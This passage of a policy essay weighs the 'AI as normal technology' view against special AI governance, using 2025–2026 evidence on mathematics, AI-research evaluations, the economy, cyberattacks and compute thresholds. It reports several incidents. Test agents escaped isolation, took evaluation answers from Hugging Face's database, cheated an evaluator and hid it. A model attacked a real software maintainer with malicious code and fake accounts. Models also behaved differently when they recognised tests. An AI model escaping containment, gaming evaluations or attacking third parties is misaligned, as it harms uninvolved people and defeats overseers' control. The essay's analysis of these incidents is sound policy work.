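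Narayanan and Kapoor recommend the fourth group because they think that limiting powerful AI to a few actors creates single points of failure. They advise governments to pursue it cautiously and be ready to change course. Governments can reverse most of the group, since a legislature can merge its regulators or restrict access to a commercial service. But nobody can recall an open-weight model, and a warning about a dangerous capability is much less useful after the developer has published the model. A government that wants to be able to change course therefore has to consider open-weight releases separately.

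### Mueller's argument that AI is only computing

Milton Mueller, who criticised the California report's history of the internet, rejects special governance for a different reason from Narayanan and Kapoor. They regard AI as a transformative technology that calls for new policies, whereas Mueller (2024), in *Rethinking AI Governance*, does not think "AI" is a useful name for something to govern. He treats AI as one function of a worldwide system of computing devices, networks, data and software. He argues that every problem now attributed to AI had already come up in the development of the internet and other computing.

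In *It's just distributed computing*, Mueller supports this with three short case studies of large-scale machine learning since the rise of the internet. He then compares five proposals for governing AI with the four parts of the system. He concludes that a government could control AI capabilities only by controlling all four, which would mean "total control of distributed computing". He would regulate particular applications instead. According to Georgia Tech's account of his research, for example, copyright law can deal with AI companies that copy data from websites, and the US Food and Drug Administration can oversee AI in medicine.

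But a technology made from familiar parts may still need its own rules. Medicines are chemicals, but they have a separate regulator because of what they do to people. AI rules also don't all have to cover every computer. The laws that California and New York passed in 2025 place their main duties on a few large developers. Mueller's objection would become stronger if many people could cheaply train dangerous models, because a similar rule would then have to cover far more people and machines.

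Regulating by application also leaves gaps. An AI agent that writes software, moves money and orders chemicals would not fall under any single regulator, and a frontier model that only its developer uses may not fall under any.

Mueller does not expect people to lose control of AI. He cites a video game in which an AI steered a boat in circles to collect points instead of finishing the race. He blames a flaw in the scoring, and says computer scientists can reprogram a machine that does something wrong. That works if they notice the fault, as they could with the boat, but his argument is less reassuring about a system that hides its behaviour. Mueller also argues that an AI would need robots, a power supply and other infrastructure to escape human control, and that physics limits what any machine can do. These are real obstacles, but an AI could pay people to do physical work, and physical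 limits may be far above human ability.

His research group still holds this view. In June 2026, Anthropic said it would be good for the world to have the option of slowing or pausing frontier AI. The Internet Governance Project's *Anthropic tries to revive the AI pause* (2026) answered that rival states would not trust one another enough to stop, and repeated the group's view that self-improving software will not lead to an "autonomous, all-powerful AI system". But an AI would not have to be all-powerful to do irreparable damage, so this argument does not answer fears about less powerful systems.

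### The position in November 2026

Narayanan and Kapoor have changed their emphasis more than Mueller has. At first they wrote little about recursive self-improvement, because they expected obstacles outside the laboratory to stop it from producing superintelligence. In Asterisk they accepted that rapid improvement in secret would be dangerous and perhaps catastrophic. They also said the normal-technology view would be proved wrong if, within a decade, someone developed and deployed AI that could do virtually everything as well as the best humans. A footnote quotes their admission that their thesis is more likely to be wrong if AI achieves recursive self-improvement.

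On 10 November 2026, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan announced a research organisation, the Societal Transformation and AI Bottlenecks Lab, in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*. They wrote that adapting to advanced AI will require "dramatic institutional change" as well as resilience. They expect capabilities to keep improving quickly and very capable models to stay widely available. They also test regularly for recursive self-improvement, by giving AI agents long, open-ended research tasks, so that society gets an early warning.

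Kapoor and colleagues still think that organisations and institutions, more than AI's capabilities, will determine how fast society changes. They criticise both people who expect superintelligence to remove every obstacle and people who want to keep existing institutions as they are. They give the example of medicine, where AI may speed up drug discovery but clinical trials take years. Kapoor and colleagues want to know how regulators could make testing faster and more efficient.

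This is in tension with the original essay, in which slow adoption was one of the main reasons to feel safe. Faster drug trials would save lives but leave less time to notice side effects, and other institutions face the same tradeoff. Reformers who remove delays to spread AI's benefits will have to replace the protection those delays gave.

The claim that familiar tools are enough has become narrower. Most of the tools Kapoor and Narayanan recommend are familiar, including audits, incident reports, access controls and licences that officials can revoke, but they no longer expect today's institutions to manage without major reform. Their case is strongest for AI that people deploy openly and can switch off, and weaker for models that companies use only internally. They partly accept this limit, since in Asterisk they supported independent safety audits of frontier systems during training,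 well before platform law would normally apply.

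## Which view does the evidence of 2025 and 2026 favour?

An observation helps decide between two views only if their supporters expected different things. Suppose supporters of special treatment gave an event a 60% chance and supporters of the normal-technology view gave it 20%. If the event happens, the odds on the special-treatment view should triple. If both groups had given it 60%, the odds should not change, however dramatic the event. Few people on either side published exact forecasts for 2026, so any comparison has to rely on what their arguments implied, which leaves some room for hindsight bias.

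### Mathematics

On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how prime numbers are distributed. He found it with the company's model Claude, according to Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (2026). The proof was written in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step, and Lean's community certified it the next day. Many other results came in the same months. *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, 2026) ranked open problems by how often papers mention them and counted 32 of the top 100 as resolved in half a year, compared with a previous record of four in a whole year.

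Both camps expected AI to keep improving, but Kapoor and Narayanan expected gradual improvement, while the *AI 2027* camp expected progress to accelerate. Progress in 2025 and 2026 was not gradual, so the *AI 2027* camp was closer.

Still, mathematics suits AI unusually well because a computer can check a proof safely and cheaply. A model can try, fail and try again, as AlphaZero did with chess. The results are evidence against the idea that invention itself must be slow, but only for work that a machine can check. In November Kapoor and colleagues wrote of a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on verifiable tasks and its performance on open-ended ones.

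### AI doing AI research

AI research falls on both sides of that divide. Two evaluations from 2026 looked at different parts of AI research, and their results seem at first to contradict each other.

In *TasteVal*, Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) tested whether models can design and interpret experiments as efficiently as human specialists. They wrote eight new tasks, on subjects such as choosing training data and making a model resist hostile prompts, and kept them secret so that no model could learn the answers in advance. The model under test describes an experiment, and a separate AI agent, the same one in every run, writes the code, runs it on a single graphics processor and reports the results. The model then designs the next experiment, and the process repeats until it has used 40 hours of processor time or five days have passed. Jaffe and Sherburn recruited 24 human researchers to work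 under the same limits, and used the best human attempt at each task as the standard.

The main measure, the compute multiplier, is the processor time the expert needed to reach a given score divided by the processor time the model needed. If the expert used 40 hours and the model used 20, the multiplier is 2. Claude Opus 5.5, the best of the 20 models, had a multiplier of 2.3, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.15 to 4.37. Its runs cost $282 on average, against $9,123 for a human expert's. The leading models' multiplier doubled every 14 months until December 2025 and has doubled about every three months since then.

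In the same runs, the quality of a model's final result relative to the expert's, ignoring the computing used, has doubled every 14.6 months since 2023, with no significant acceleration. So models now reach good results much sooner, but the results themselves are improving far more slowly. An AI reviewer also sorted 540 of the models' submissions by originality and found none with a component new to the literature. The human experts' submissions contained none either, so the tasks may leave little room for invention.

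Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) set AI agents a much less defined task in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*. They took the central questions of two unpublished papers that human researchers had submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. For each question, an agent running Claude Opus 4.8 had six days, $3,000 worth of model use, extra computing power and web access to produce a paper good enough for such a conference. The researchers who wrote the original papers then graded the agents' work as reviewers would. One paper scored 2 out of 6 and the other scored 1, both clear rejections.

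The agents did all the engineering without human help, but their research decisions were poor. They proposed directions close to those the human authors had taken, then dropped them after tests on small or artificial datasets. Both agents gave up their most ambitious aims within ten hours. When AI reviewers criticised the drafts, the agents added caveats instead of changing the research. They left more than half the model budget unspent and exceeded explicit length limits. When the researchers repeated one of the experiments with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, nearly all the same faults appeared.

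Two papers are a very small sample. The graders knew that an AI had written the work, and may have preferred their own way of answering the question. Kapoor and Narayanan, who both took part, have a public position on self-improving AI. But the team also included people from the UK AI Security Institute and several universities, and it published the expert reviews.

Newer models explain only part of the difference between the two evaluations, since Opus 4.8, the model whose papers failed, scored 0.84 on *TasteVal*, not far below the best human experts. The help the agents received matters more. *TasteVal* gives agents a problem and a scoring program that soon shows whether the last experiment helped. An agent writing a paper must decide what evidence would answer the question and notice for itself when an approach has failed.

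Jaffe and Sherburn removed some of this help from four of their tasks by withholding the scoring rule and the data that models normally use to check their progress. The multiplier of an earlier model, Opus 5.0, fell from 1.12 to 0.54. With so few tasks, the drop could be chance, and the human experts had not worked under the same restrictions. But in *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) found a similar weakness when they asked models to pick the better of two proposals for AI safety research. Claude Fable 5 agreed with experienced researchers on 60% of the pairs. The researchers agreed with one another on an estimated 77%, and guessing would give 50%.

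AI can be better than experts at improving a given metric and still be poor at deciding which metrics are worth improving. How much this slows AI research depends on what share of the work AI can speed up. Under Amdahl's law, a rule from computer engineering, if AI does half of a project a hundred times faster and the rest no faster, the whole project goes only about twice as fast. If AI speeds up 90% of the work by the same factor, the project goes about nine times as fast. Nobody has a good estimate of the real share for AI research.

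The rejected papers are what Kapoor and Narayanan would have expected, and the three-month doubling time is closer to what the *AI 2027* camp expected. Neither result shows that AI can already run the whole cycle of recursive self-improvement. But the doubling time suggests that a legislature should not count on the remaining obstacles lasting long, because developers have strong reasons to train models in the skills the models lack.

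### Use and the economy

UN News (2026) reported in July that more than a billion people worldwide use conversational AI every week. The best-known comparison with earlier technologies comes from a survey of American adults by the economists Alexander Bick, Adam Blandin and David Deming. In August 2025, less than three years after ChatGPT's release, about 55% of people aged 18 to 64 used generative AI. About 20% used a personal computer three years after IBM launched its PC, and about 30% used the internet three years after it opened fully to commercial traffic.

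In their essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Narayanan and Kapoor objected to an earlier round of this comparison because it ignores how much people use the technology. Someone who asks a chatbot for a recipe once a week counts as a user, just like a programmer who works with one all day. A personal computer also cost thousands of dollars, while anybody with a phone can try a chatbot for free. Bick, Blandin and Deming's own figures partly support the objection. In August 2025, American workers spent only about 6% of their working hours using generative AI, though that share had grown quickly from about 4% nine months earlier.

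The national statistics show no transformation yet. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics reported in November 2026 that output per hour in nonfarm businesses was 2.1% higher than a year earlier, close to its average growth since the 1940s and at the low end of its range over the past two years. Unemployment was 4.0% in November, although employers cut 6,000 jobs overall, according to HRD America's *November jobs report shows surprise loss of 6,000 U.S. jobs* (2026).

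Fortune's *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (2026) reports that Goldman Sachs counted 208,000 layoffs that companies blamed on AI between May 2023 and October 2026. That is about 5,000 a month, compared with the more than 1.5 million people US employers have recently dismissed in a typical month. Companies may blame AI for cuts they would have made anyway, or may stop hiring without announcing layoffs, so the count could overstate or understate AI's effect on jobs. Goldman also estimated that construction work tied to data centres was 319,000 jobs above trend.

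Ordinary economic growth in 2026 is roughly what the normal-technology view's comparison with electricity implies. It is weaker evidence against the *AI 2027* camp than it looks, because that camp expects the largest early effects inside AI companies, where faster research would produce better models long before it raised national productivity. Ordinary growth is therefore compatible with both views, but it counts against the prediction that chatbots alone would transform the economy within three years.

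### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026 Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, found an AI agent inside its systems. On 21 July OpenAI (2026) disclosed that its models were responsible. OpenAI had been testing how well they could break into computers, and had deliberately made them less likely to refuse. The models included GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable research prototype that OpenAI never intended to release.

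OpenAI meant to keep the test isolated from the internet, but the models got out of the test environment, worked out that Hugging Face might hold the answers, and took them from its production database. OpenAI thought the models were "hyperfocused" on the narrow goal of a good score. Hugging Face's security staff and AI agents detected and stopped the intrusion. OpenAI then deactivated the prototype and tightened its controls, which slowed its research. It later found that the models had also used accounts on four other services.

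The UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, which has 40 experts, chose this incident for its first thematic brief, *AI Agents, Misalignment and the Risk of Losing Human Control*. The brief covers OpenAI's cybersecurity training and tests from May to July. In that period, agents also communicated between runs that OpenAI meant to keep separate, cheated an evaluator and tried to hide it, all without a human directing the individual steps.

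The panel gave two interpretations of the incident in its press release, *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026). The "default interpretation" is that people overlooked basic cybersecurity. The more serious one is that present training methods can lead agents to adopt goals of their own, knowingly break safety instructions and conceal what they do. The panel did not estimate how likely a severe loss of control is, or when one might happen. It warned that stopping this incident gives no assurance about more capable agents.

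Tucker, Dignum and Ericson (2026), in *The UN's AI Panel Sees Misalignment. We See Corporate (Mis)Behavior*, object that the panel treated a failure of corporate oversight as a technical mystery. They would rely on corporate liability, which courts already know how to apply. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) supports their view, because a company that has seen warning signs can be negligent in the ordinary sense.

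But the two readings are compatible, because OpenAI can be at fault for failing to contain its models and the models can still be dangerous. Liability gives OpenAI a reason to build better barriers, and how good they have to be depends on how the models behave. Narayanan and Kapoor's advice to limit what AI can access is still good, but the incident shows that it is harder to follow than it sounds. A leading developer failed to contain its own system, even in a test specifically about hacking.

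Other parts of the incident favour the normal-technology view. The victim's defences worked, and the damage was repairable. The incident was also the kind of near miss that Weil needs for his scheme of punitive damages, and it came before any catastrophe. That makes a world with no warning shots somewhat less likely, but does not rule it out, because other systems may misbehave without anyone noticing.

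### The UK institute's tests

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research organisation, had a similar experience the same month. AISI (2026) describes how models in the institute's cybersecurity tests acted against real people who had nothing to do with the tests. In the worst case, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a software project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer to accept it.

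According to AISI figures quoted in Constellation Research's *UK's AISI finds 19 instances*, the institute ran one challenge 122 times with several models, and in 10 runs an agent took unsanctioned action on the live internet. Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 unsanctioned actions. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 took such action in nine of its 43 runs, or 21%. The other models did so in one of their 79 runs.

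These rates come from unusual conditions. The institute had deliberately given the agents internet access, and Anthropic's safeguards for general-release models were off. iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* adds that the developer refused the code, that AISI found no resulting harm, and that the tests do not reflect commercial use of the model.

AISI then recreated the situation in a simulation with no real targets to find out why the model had behaved this way. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) reports that the model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were part of the test. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when researchers asked it directly, that an attack would harm real people. Telling the model that the target was a real and unrelated person did not lower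 the rate of attack, according to AISI. The problem was most prominent in Mythos 5, but models from other companies gave similar results.

A model may behave differently when it picks up signs that it is in a simulation, which is normally a good reason to discount simulated attacks as evidence. The discount should be smaller here because a real incident involving the same kind of reasoning came first. Järviniemi and colleagues recommend that evaluators treat bad behaviour as important evidence even when a model writes that it is in a test. Newer Claude models attacked less often in the simulation, but they also wrote more often that they were being tested, so it is uncertain whether they would attack less often outside it.

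Cases of AI models gaining unauthorised access to other organisations' systems seem to be rare outside hacking tests. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four, all in cybersecurity tests where its models had wrongly been told that they had no internet connection. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no other case as severe. Most of those transcripts gave the model no opportunity to attack anyone, so dividing four by 481 million would give a misleadingly low rate.

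These findings do little to show which camp is right, because both agreed in Asterisk in 2025 that AI systems would remain misaligned in ways that evaluations often miss. But the findings count against Narayanan and Kapoor's original argument for trusting a system that has done well in lesser tasks, because Mythos 5 could give the right answer when asked and still attack.

### Attacks by people

On 24 November 2026 Britain's National Cyber Security Centre said it had seen "a marked rise" since September in cyberattacks that used AI. The agency found that attackers had become faster, cheaper and more persistent, largely by combining freely available hacking software with cheap open models or illegally resold access to commercial ones (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*). None of the weaknesses they exploited were new. According to CyberScoop's account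 of the announcement, good security practice would have prevented nearly all the attacks the agency had seen.

This is close to what Kapoor and Narayanan predicted. The finding also counts against relying on nonproliferation, since many attackers used models that anyone can download. But even effective defences don't protect organisations that haven't adopted them. In *Cyber chief*, the NCSC blamed years of "tech on the cheap" for leaving British organisations exposed.

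Defenders have gained from AI as well. *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026) quotes Richard Horne, head of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, as saying that large software companies now fix hundreds of flaws in one update. The developers of the Linux kernel, the core of an operating system that runs much of the internet, patched more than a thousand in one month. But as software makers find flaws faster, organisations with few technical staff, such as a hospital with two technicians, have more patches to install.

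A week after its November finding, the NCSC sounded more alarmed, telling all organisations in *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* that frontier models have changed the calculation of risk. According to KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change*, the reason was that two models had solved the hardest hacking exercise AISI has built, which had no deliberately planted flaw. The exercise was a simulation, whereas the November finding concerned real attacks. Together, the two results suggest that familiar defences were good enough for the attackers of autumn 2026, most of whom did not have the best models.

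The PHP flaws of October 2026 tested resilience on a larger scale. PHP, a programming language, runs an estimated 70% of websites. On 21 October its maintainers released emergency fixes for two critical flaws that researchers had found with the help of OpenAI's and Google's models (The Next Web, 2026, *PHP rushes out emergency patches*). Word had leaked early, and many people feared that attackers using AI would strike before websites could update. The BBC, the Wikimedia Foundation and others temporarily limited access to their own sites (TechTarget, 2026, *PHP2Shell postmortem*).

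Five days later, attackers had broken into a researcher's deliberately vulnerable decoy servers, but nobody had reported mass exploitation, according to SC Media UK's *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive* (2026). By contrast, WannaCry spread in 2017 through organisations that hadn't installed a patch released two months earlier. The PHP case is the best evidence so far that a society can absorb a sudden AI-driven shock with familiar methods. But it is only one case, and the conditions were favourable. Friendly researchers found the flaws first, a fix existed within days, and a website can go offline for an afternoon. An electricity network can't easily do that, and a software update can't protect people from a new biological virus.

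### The two views against the evidence

| Observation | What the normal-technology view implied | What the special-treatment view implied | How far it discriminates |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32 of the 100 most-discussed open problems in mathematics resolved in six months | Gradual improvement | Accelerating improvement | Moderately, for special treatment, but only where a machine can check the work |
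| Models' efficiency at designing experiments doubles about every three months | Progress on measurable tasks, with obstacles elsewhere | Fast progress towards automated AI research | Somewhat, for special treatment |
| Experts reject both papers written by AI agents | Failure on open-ended work | Failure for now, then rapid improvement | Somewhat, for the normal-technology view; two papers only |
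| Over a billion weekly users, but a small share of working hours | Wide but shallow use at first | Quick adoption by the boldest users | Hardly |
| US productivity up 2.1% in a year, unemployment at 4.0% | Slow economic effects | Large effects, starting inside AI companies | Moderately on the pace of economic change, hardly on danger |
| OpenAI's models break into Hugging Face during a test | Ordinary security failures that other defences catch | Harm before release, by means nobody requested | Weakly, as both descriptions fit |
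| Mythos 5 takes unsanctioned action in 9 of 43 runs | Continuing misalignment, so limit access | Continuing misalignment, which limits on access will not always contain | Hardly |
| AI-assisted attacks rise, but good practice would stop nearly all | Familiar defences keep working | Attackers gain faster than defenders | Moderately, for the normal-technology view, at the level of AI most attackers had in autumn 2026 |
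| No reported mass exploitation five days after the PHP fixes | Quick patching contains the damage | Attackers with AI outrun the patches | Somewhat, for the normal-technology view; one favourable case |

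## How early should preparation begin?

Nothing that happened in 2025 and 2026 settled how dangerous superintelligence would be or when it might arrive. Governments still have to decide when to start preparing, and waiting until experts agree is one possible decision.

### The Collingridge dilemma and its relatives

David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, described the general problem in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). While a technology is new, people can change its course easily but don't know which effects they should prevent. Once the effects are obvious, jobs, buildings and habits depend on the technology, and "change has become expensive, difficult and time consuming". In one of his examples, a British royal commission in the 1900s thought the most serious problem with cars was the dust they threw up from untarred roads, so an early law would probably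 have dealt with dust. By the time people understood congestion and exhaust fumes, they had built their cities around cars.

Collingridge doubted that better forecasting would solve the dilemma. He advised decision-makers to prefer choices they could easily correct later and technologies that tolerate mistakes.

The pacing problem is the tendency of technology to change faster than the law. It would exist even if everybody knew a technology's effects, because lawmaking takes time. The European Commission's April 2021 proposal for the AI Act had no specific duties for general-purpose models. ChatGPT appeared 19 months later, and legislators had to add such duties before they adopted the act in 2024.

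The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes an "evidence dilemma" in which AI systems improve quickly, but evidence about their risks emerges slowly and is hard to assess. A government that acts too early may entrench measures that don't work, while one that waits for conclusive data may leave society exposed to serious harm. According to Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026), the UN's panel on AI similarly warned in July that it may be too late to act by the time the evidence is clear. Yoshua Bengio chaired the safety report and co-chairs the UN panel, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it would be if the two groups had separate leaders.

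AI may also be an exception to Collingridge's assumption that people learn more about a technology as it matures. More years of driving produced better evidence about cars. But Bengio and colleagues found that testing AI models before release has become harder, because models more often recognise tests or exploit loopholes in them. A government that waits could therefore have less reliable evidence about more powerful systems.

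### What a delay could cost

A simple calculation shows why some people are in a hurry. Suppose each year without adequate rules carries a 1% chance of an irreversible disaster, and the rules remove the danger completely once they are in force. The chance of getting through 15 years without the rules is then 0.99 to the 15th power, or about 86%, which leaves about a 14% chance of disaster.

**Illustration only: chance of an irreversible disaster during the delay**

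| Assumed yearly chance | 2-year delay | 15-year delay |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2% | 14% |
| 0.1% | 0.2% | 1.5% |
| Zero | Zero | Zero |

The EU and Britain took slightly more than fifteen years to adopt general duties for social media, and two years would be fast for a major law. If the yearly chance of catastrophe is 1%, waiting fifteen years instead of two adds 12 percentage points of risk, which could justify very expensive precautions. At 0.1%, it adds 1.3 points, which is still a lot if the catastrophe would kill everyone. If the chance is zero, waiting adds no risk of this kind, and hurrying would bring only the drawbacks of a premature law.

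The case for haste therefore depends on an estimate that nobody can give a firm basis. Narayanan and Kapoor distrust such estimates for this reason, since in practice they are personal judgements that often differ by orders of magnitude. A tenfold difference is enough to move from the table's first row to its second. Narayanan and Kapoor add that each policy's effects are just as uncertain, including whether it would raise or lower the risk. They also point out that treating extinction as an almost infinite loss can make even a minuscule probability seem to justify anything.

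The illustration also overstates how effective the rules would be. If they only halved a yearly risk of 1%, adopting them after two years instead of 15 would reduce the total risk over the 15 years from 14% to about 8%. If they did not work at all, adopting them early would gain nothing, however high the risk. The yearly risk is also unlikely to be constant. If it were zero for ten years and 1% afterwards, a two-year delay would be harmless and a 15-year delay would carry a risk of about 5%.

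Narayanan and Kapoor's objection is a good reason not to base a drastic policy on somebody's estimate of the risk. It is a weaker reason to wait, because a government that waits is itself assuming that the risk is small. Officials can avoid choosing a number by asking how high the risk would have to be to justify a particular measure. A duty to report serious incidents might occupy a few employees at each large developer, so it would be worthwhile even at a yearly risk far below 0.1%. Only a much higher risk would justify stopping all frontier training for several years, and a government would have to defend that policy to people who reasonably believe the risk is zero.

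### What the forecasters expect

On 25 November 2026, Shane Legg, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, put the chance of "minimal AGI" before 2028 at over 50% and provisionally estimated it at 65%, according to Digg's *Shane Legg gives 'Minimal AGI' before 2028 a 65% shot* (2026). Legg defines minimal AGI as an artificial agent that can do the kinds of cognitive tasks that people can typically do.

*Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), from the Forecasting Research Institute, reports much later dates for a more demanding milestone. In April and May, the institute asked a panel when AI would outperform 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation. Assuming it happens this century, the median answer among experts was 2050. Among superforecasters, people with outstanding records in forecasting competitions, it was 2047.

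Different definitions could explain much of the gap of about two decades. An AI might match a typical person at most mental work and still be worse than a very good judge or diplomat, and a single such occupation would delay the institute's milestone. Both forecasts could therefore be right. Neither is a forecast of superintelligence, though the institute's milestone is close to the AI that OpenAI in 2023 thought conceivable within ten years. The institute's panel answered before the mathematical results of the autumn and might give earlier dates now. Legg has seen more of the technology from the inside, but he works for a company that sells it.

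A median is a poor date to plan for because half the probability lies before it. A town that builds its flood wall only as high as the median year's highest water will flood about every second year. Even a government that gave Legg only a one-in-ten chance of being right would face a 6.5% chance of minimal AGI before 2028 on that basis alone. Minimal AGI may not be dangerous, though, and AI could become dangerous before reaching that level.

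How early to begin also depends on how long each preparation takes. If Legg is right, governments have roughly a year, less than many of them need to set up an agency, so they would have to rely on existing laws and staff. If the institute's median is right, they have two decades and would have time to discard their first attempt and try again. Bengio and colleagues thought it plausible that progress until 2030 could slow, continue at its recent rate or accelerate dramatically.

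### How an early rule can miss its target

Compute thresholds show what can go wrong when legislators write a forecast into law. President Biden's 2023 executive order set a reporting threshold of 10²⁶ operations. California legislators used the same figure in the bill Governor Newsom vetoed in 2024 and in SB 53, which he signed in 2025. As far as outsiders could tell, no model had reached that threshold in 2023, so it was supposed to cover the next, more dangerous generation.

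In December 2026 Anthropic's chief science officer disclosed in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) that the company had trained most of the Claude models it released that year with fewer than 10²⁶ operations. Kaplan added that some of these models had advanced the frontier, and that public estimates of their training compute had typically been too high. Outsiders therefore could not reliably tell which models had exceeded 10²⁶ operations.

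The main reason is that developers keep finding better algorithms and data. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* explains that the compute needed to reach a given capability falls severalfold each year, and possibly by a factor of ten or more. If a capability took 10²⁶ operations in 2024 and the requirement falls to a third each year, the same capability takes about 10²⁵ operations in 2026. If the requirement falls to a tenth each year, it takes 10²⁴. Models also improve when they use more compute on each answer, which a limit on training does not count.

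The threshold has not failed completely. In *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), a discussion on the forum LessWrong, one commenter points out that the word "most" leaves room for Anthropic's largest models to be above 10²⁶. A company with even one such model can remain subject to the California law, though the duties for frontier models don't apply to its smaller models. backslashN worries more about international agreements that would depend on monitoring the largest computing clusters. If developers can build dangerous models with less computing power than expected, they could do so in clusters that nobody monitors.

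Falling costs can also make a threshold too broad. A draft federal bill would treat models above 10²⁵ operations as frontier systems. In October 2026 David Sacks, an investor who has advised President Trump on AI, objected that the bill would eventually cover much smaller startups (24/7 Wall St., *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns*, 2026). As computing gets cheaper, more companies can exceed a fixed threshold with models that are no longer remarkable. Lowering the threshold to catch the most efficient developers would bring in even more of these companies.

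The vetoed California bill had a different weakness. It covered only models that took more than 10²⁶ operations and more than $100 million to train. Analysts at the Center for a New American Security projected that the cost of that much computation could fall from about $155 million in 2024 to $31 million by 2029. If that happened, the bill would have stopped covering large models as they became cheaper to train. An early draft also covered any model likely to perform as well as those above the compute threshold, which would have accounted for better algorithms, but legislators removed that clause under political pressure.

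Bommasani and colleagues consider thresholds imperfect but necessary, and recommend that governments be able to replace the metric a threshold uses as well as change its value. California's law has a modest version of this. A state department must recommend updates to the law's definitions every year, but the legislature still has to pass them.

### What could replace the compute threshold

| Trigger for a legal duty | Advantage | Weakness |
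|---|---|---|
| Results of capability tests | Closest to the danger itself | Models may recognise a test, and good tests are hard to write |
| Pretraining loss | Helps to predict a model's strength | Leaves out everything a model learns in later training |
| Number of users | Shows how many people a fault could affect | Misses models that only their developer uses |
| The developer's size or research spending | Can cover all of a company's models, including unreleased ones | Misses a small company with an unusually efficient method |
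| AI's share of AI research | Tracks progress towards recursive self-improvement | Only the developer has the data |

Capability tests would be the natural choice, but a law that relied entirely on them could miss the moment when its duties should begin. The research organisation METR, which runs many of these tests, concludes in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) that the capabilities most relevant to automating AI research are also becoming harder to measure.

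Pretraining loss measures how well a model predicts text before its developer trains it to be a useful assistant. OpenAI's chief scientist proposed it in November 2026 as one basis for pacing new model development. Kaplan likes it as a research tool but warns that it has drawbacks as the basis for a limit. It does not capture what models gain from reinforcement learning, the later stage at which they learn to write code and solve scientific problems, so a company could stay within its limit while its models became much better at hacking.

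Assessments can also follow a fixed schedule. A Massachusetts proposal would require big developers to hire independent evaluators to assess catastrophic risks every four months, according to The Information's *Anthropic Splits From Google, OpenAI Over State AI Safety Bill*. Officials wouldn't have to decide which new models to inspect. But models can change a great deal between scheduled reviews, so this requirement works best if developers must also report important changes immediately.

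Other proposals concern the whole company instead of one training run. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* suggests disclosing how much of a company's AI research is done by AI, how well people oversee its agents, and what it uses its compute for. Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, describe how companies might disclose their compute use. Each company would log the hours, chip type, user and model for every computing job, then publish the share of compute that went to making AI more capable. In their example, this share is 66% without an agreement to slow down, while under an agreement it is 20% and another 51% goes to serving customers.

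Such a measure would still work if each training run needed less computation, because a company that saves computation on one model usually uses it for another experiment. The main difficulty is cheating: Dean and Larsen admit that their basic method is not robust enough to verify a slowdown, since companies would have a strong reason to mislabel their work. They argue that stronger audits could limit the error to about 6%, but nobody has yet tested this design on a company determined to cheat.

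For now, the developer's size is probably the best test of who must report, because officials can check it without understanding the models. Capability tests are better for deciding what a developer must do next. A size test would miss a small company with a dangerous model, so a law also needs to let officials add a developer by name.

### Preparing without a forecast

A conditional commitment is a promise to do something specific if a specific event occurs, such as tightening security when a model passes a certain hacking test. Such a promise is attractive because people who disagree about the future can all accept it. Someone who thinks the event will never happen expects never to have to act on the promise. OpenAI's proposal for pacing has this form, as Kaplan explains. Each laboratory would adopt "common limits" and commit not to cross one until its ability to understand and monitor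 AI had reached a particular milestone.

The weak point of a conditional commitment is who decides whether the condition has been met. Bengio and colleagues counted 12 companies that published or updated safety frameworks in 2025, but most efforts to manage the risks remained voluntary. A company under pressure from a competitor can reinterpret the condition or withdraw the commitment. A legislature could make the commitment binding and have an outside body judge the evidence. Even then, a model might pass several limits between one test and the next, so the limits have to leave a margin for unexpected progress.

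Mandatory reporting helps supply the missing evidence. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026) interprets California's SB 53 as a response to the evidence dilemma. Companies design their own safety practices and disclose the evidence behind them, while public bodies get powers to verify the companies' claims. New York and Illinois have also passed laws on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reports (AEI, *Regulating the Frontier*, 2026). A reporting duty commits a state to little if the danger turns out to be small, and it gives later legislators evidence to work with.

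METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) shows the limits of disclosure. METR got unusually good access to the company and could freely publish its main conclusions about risk. But Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it wanted to avoid helping other developers. Much of this evidence also had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both organizations were very uncertain about it. A legal power to inspect would let officials see such material without publishing it, though they might not agree on what it meant either.

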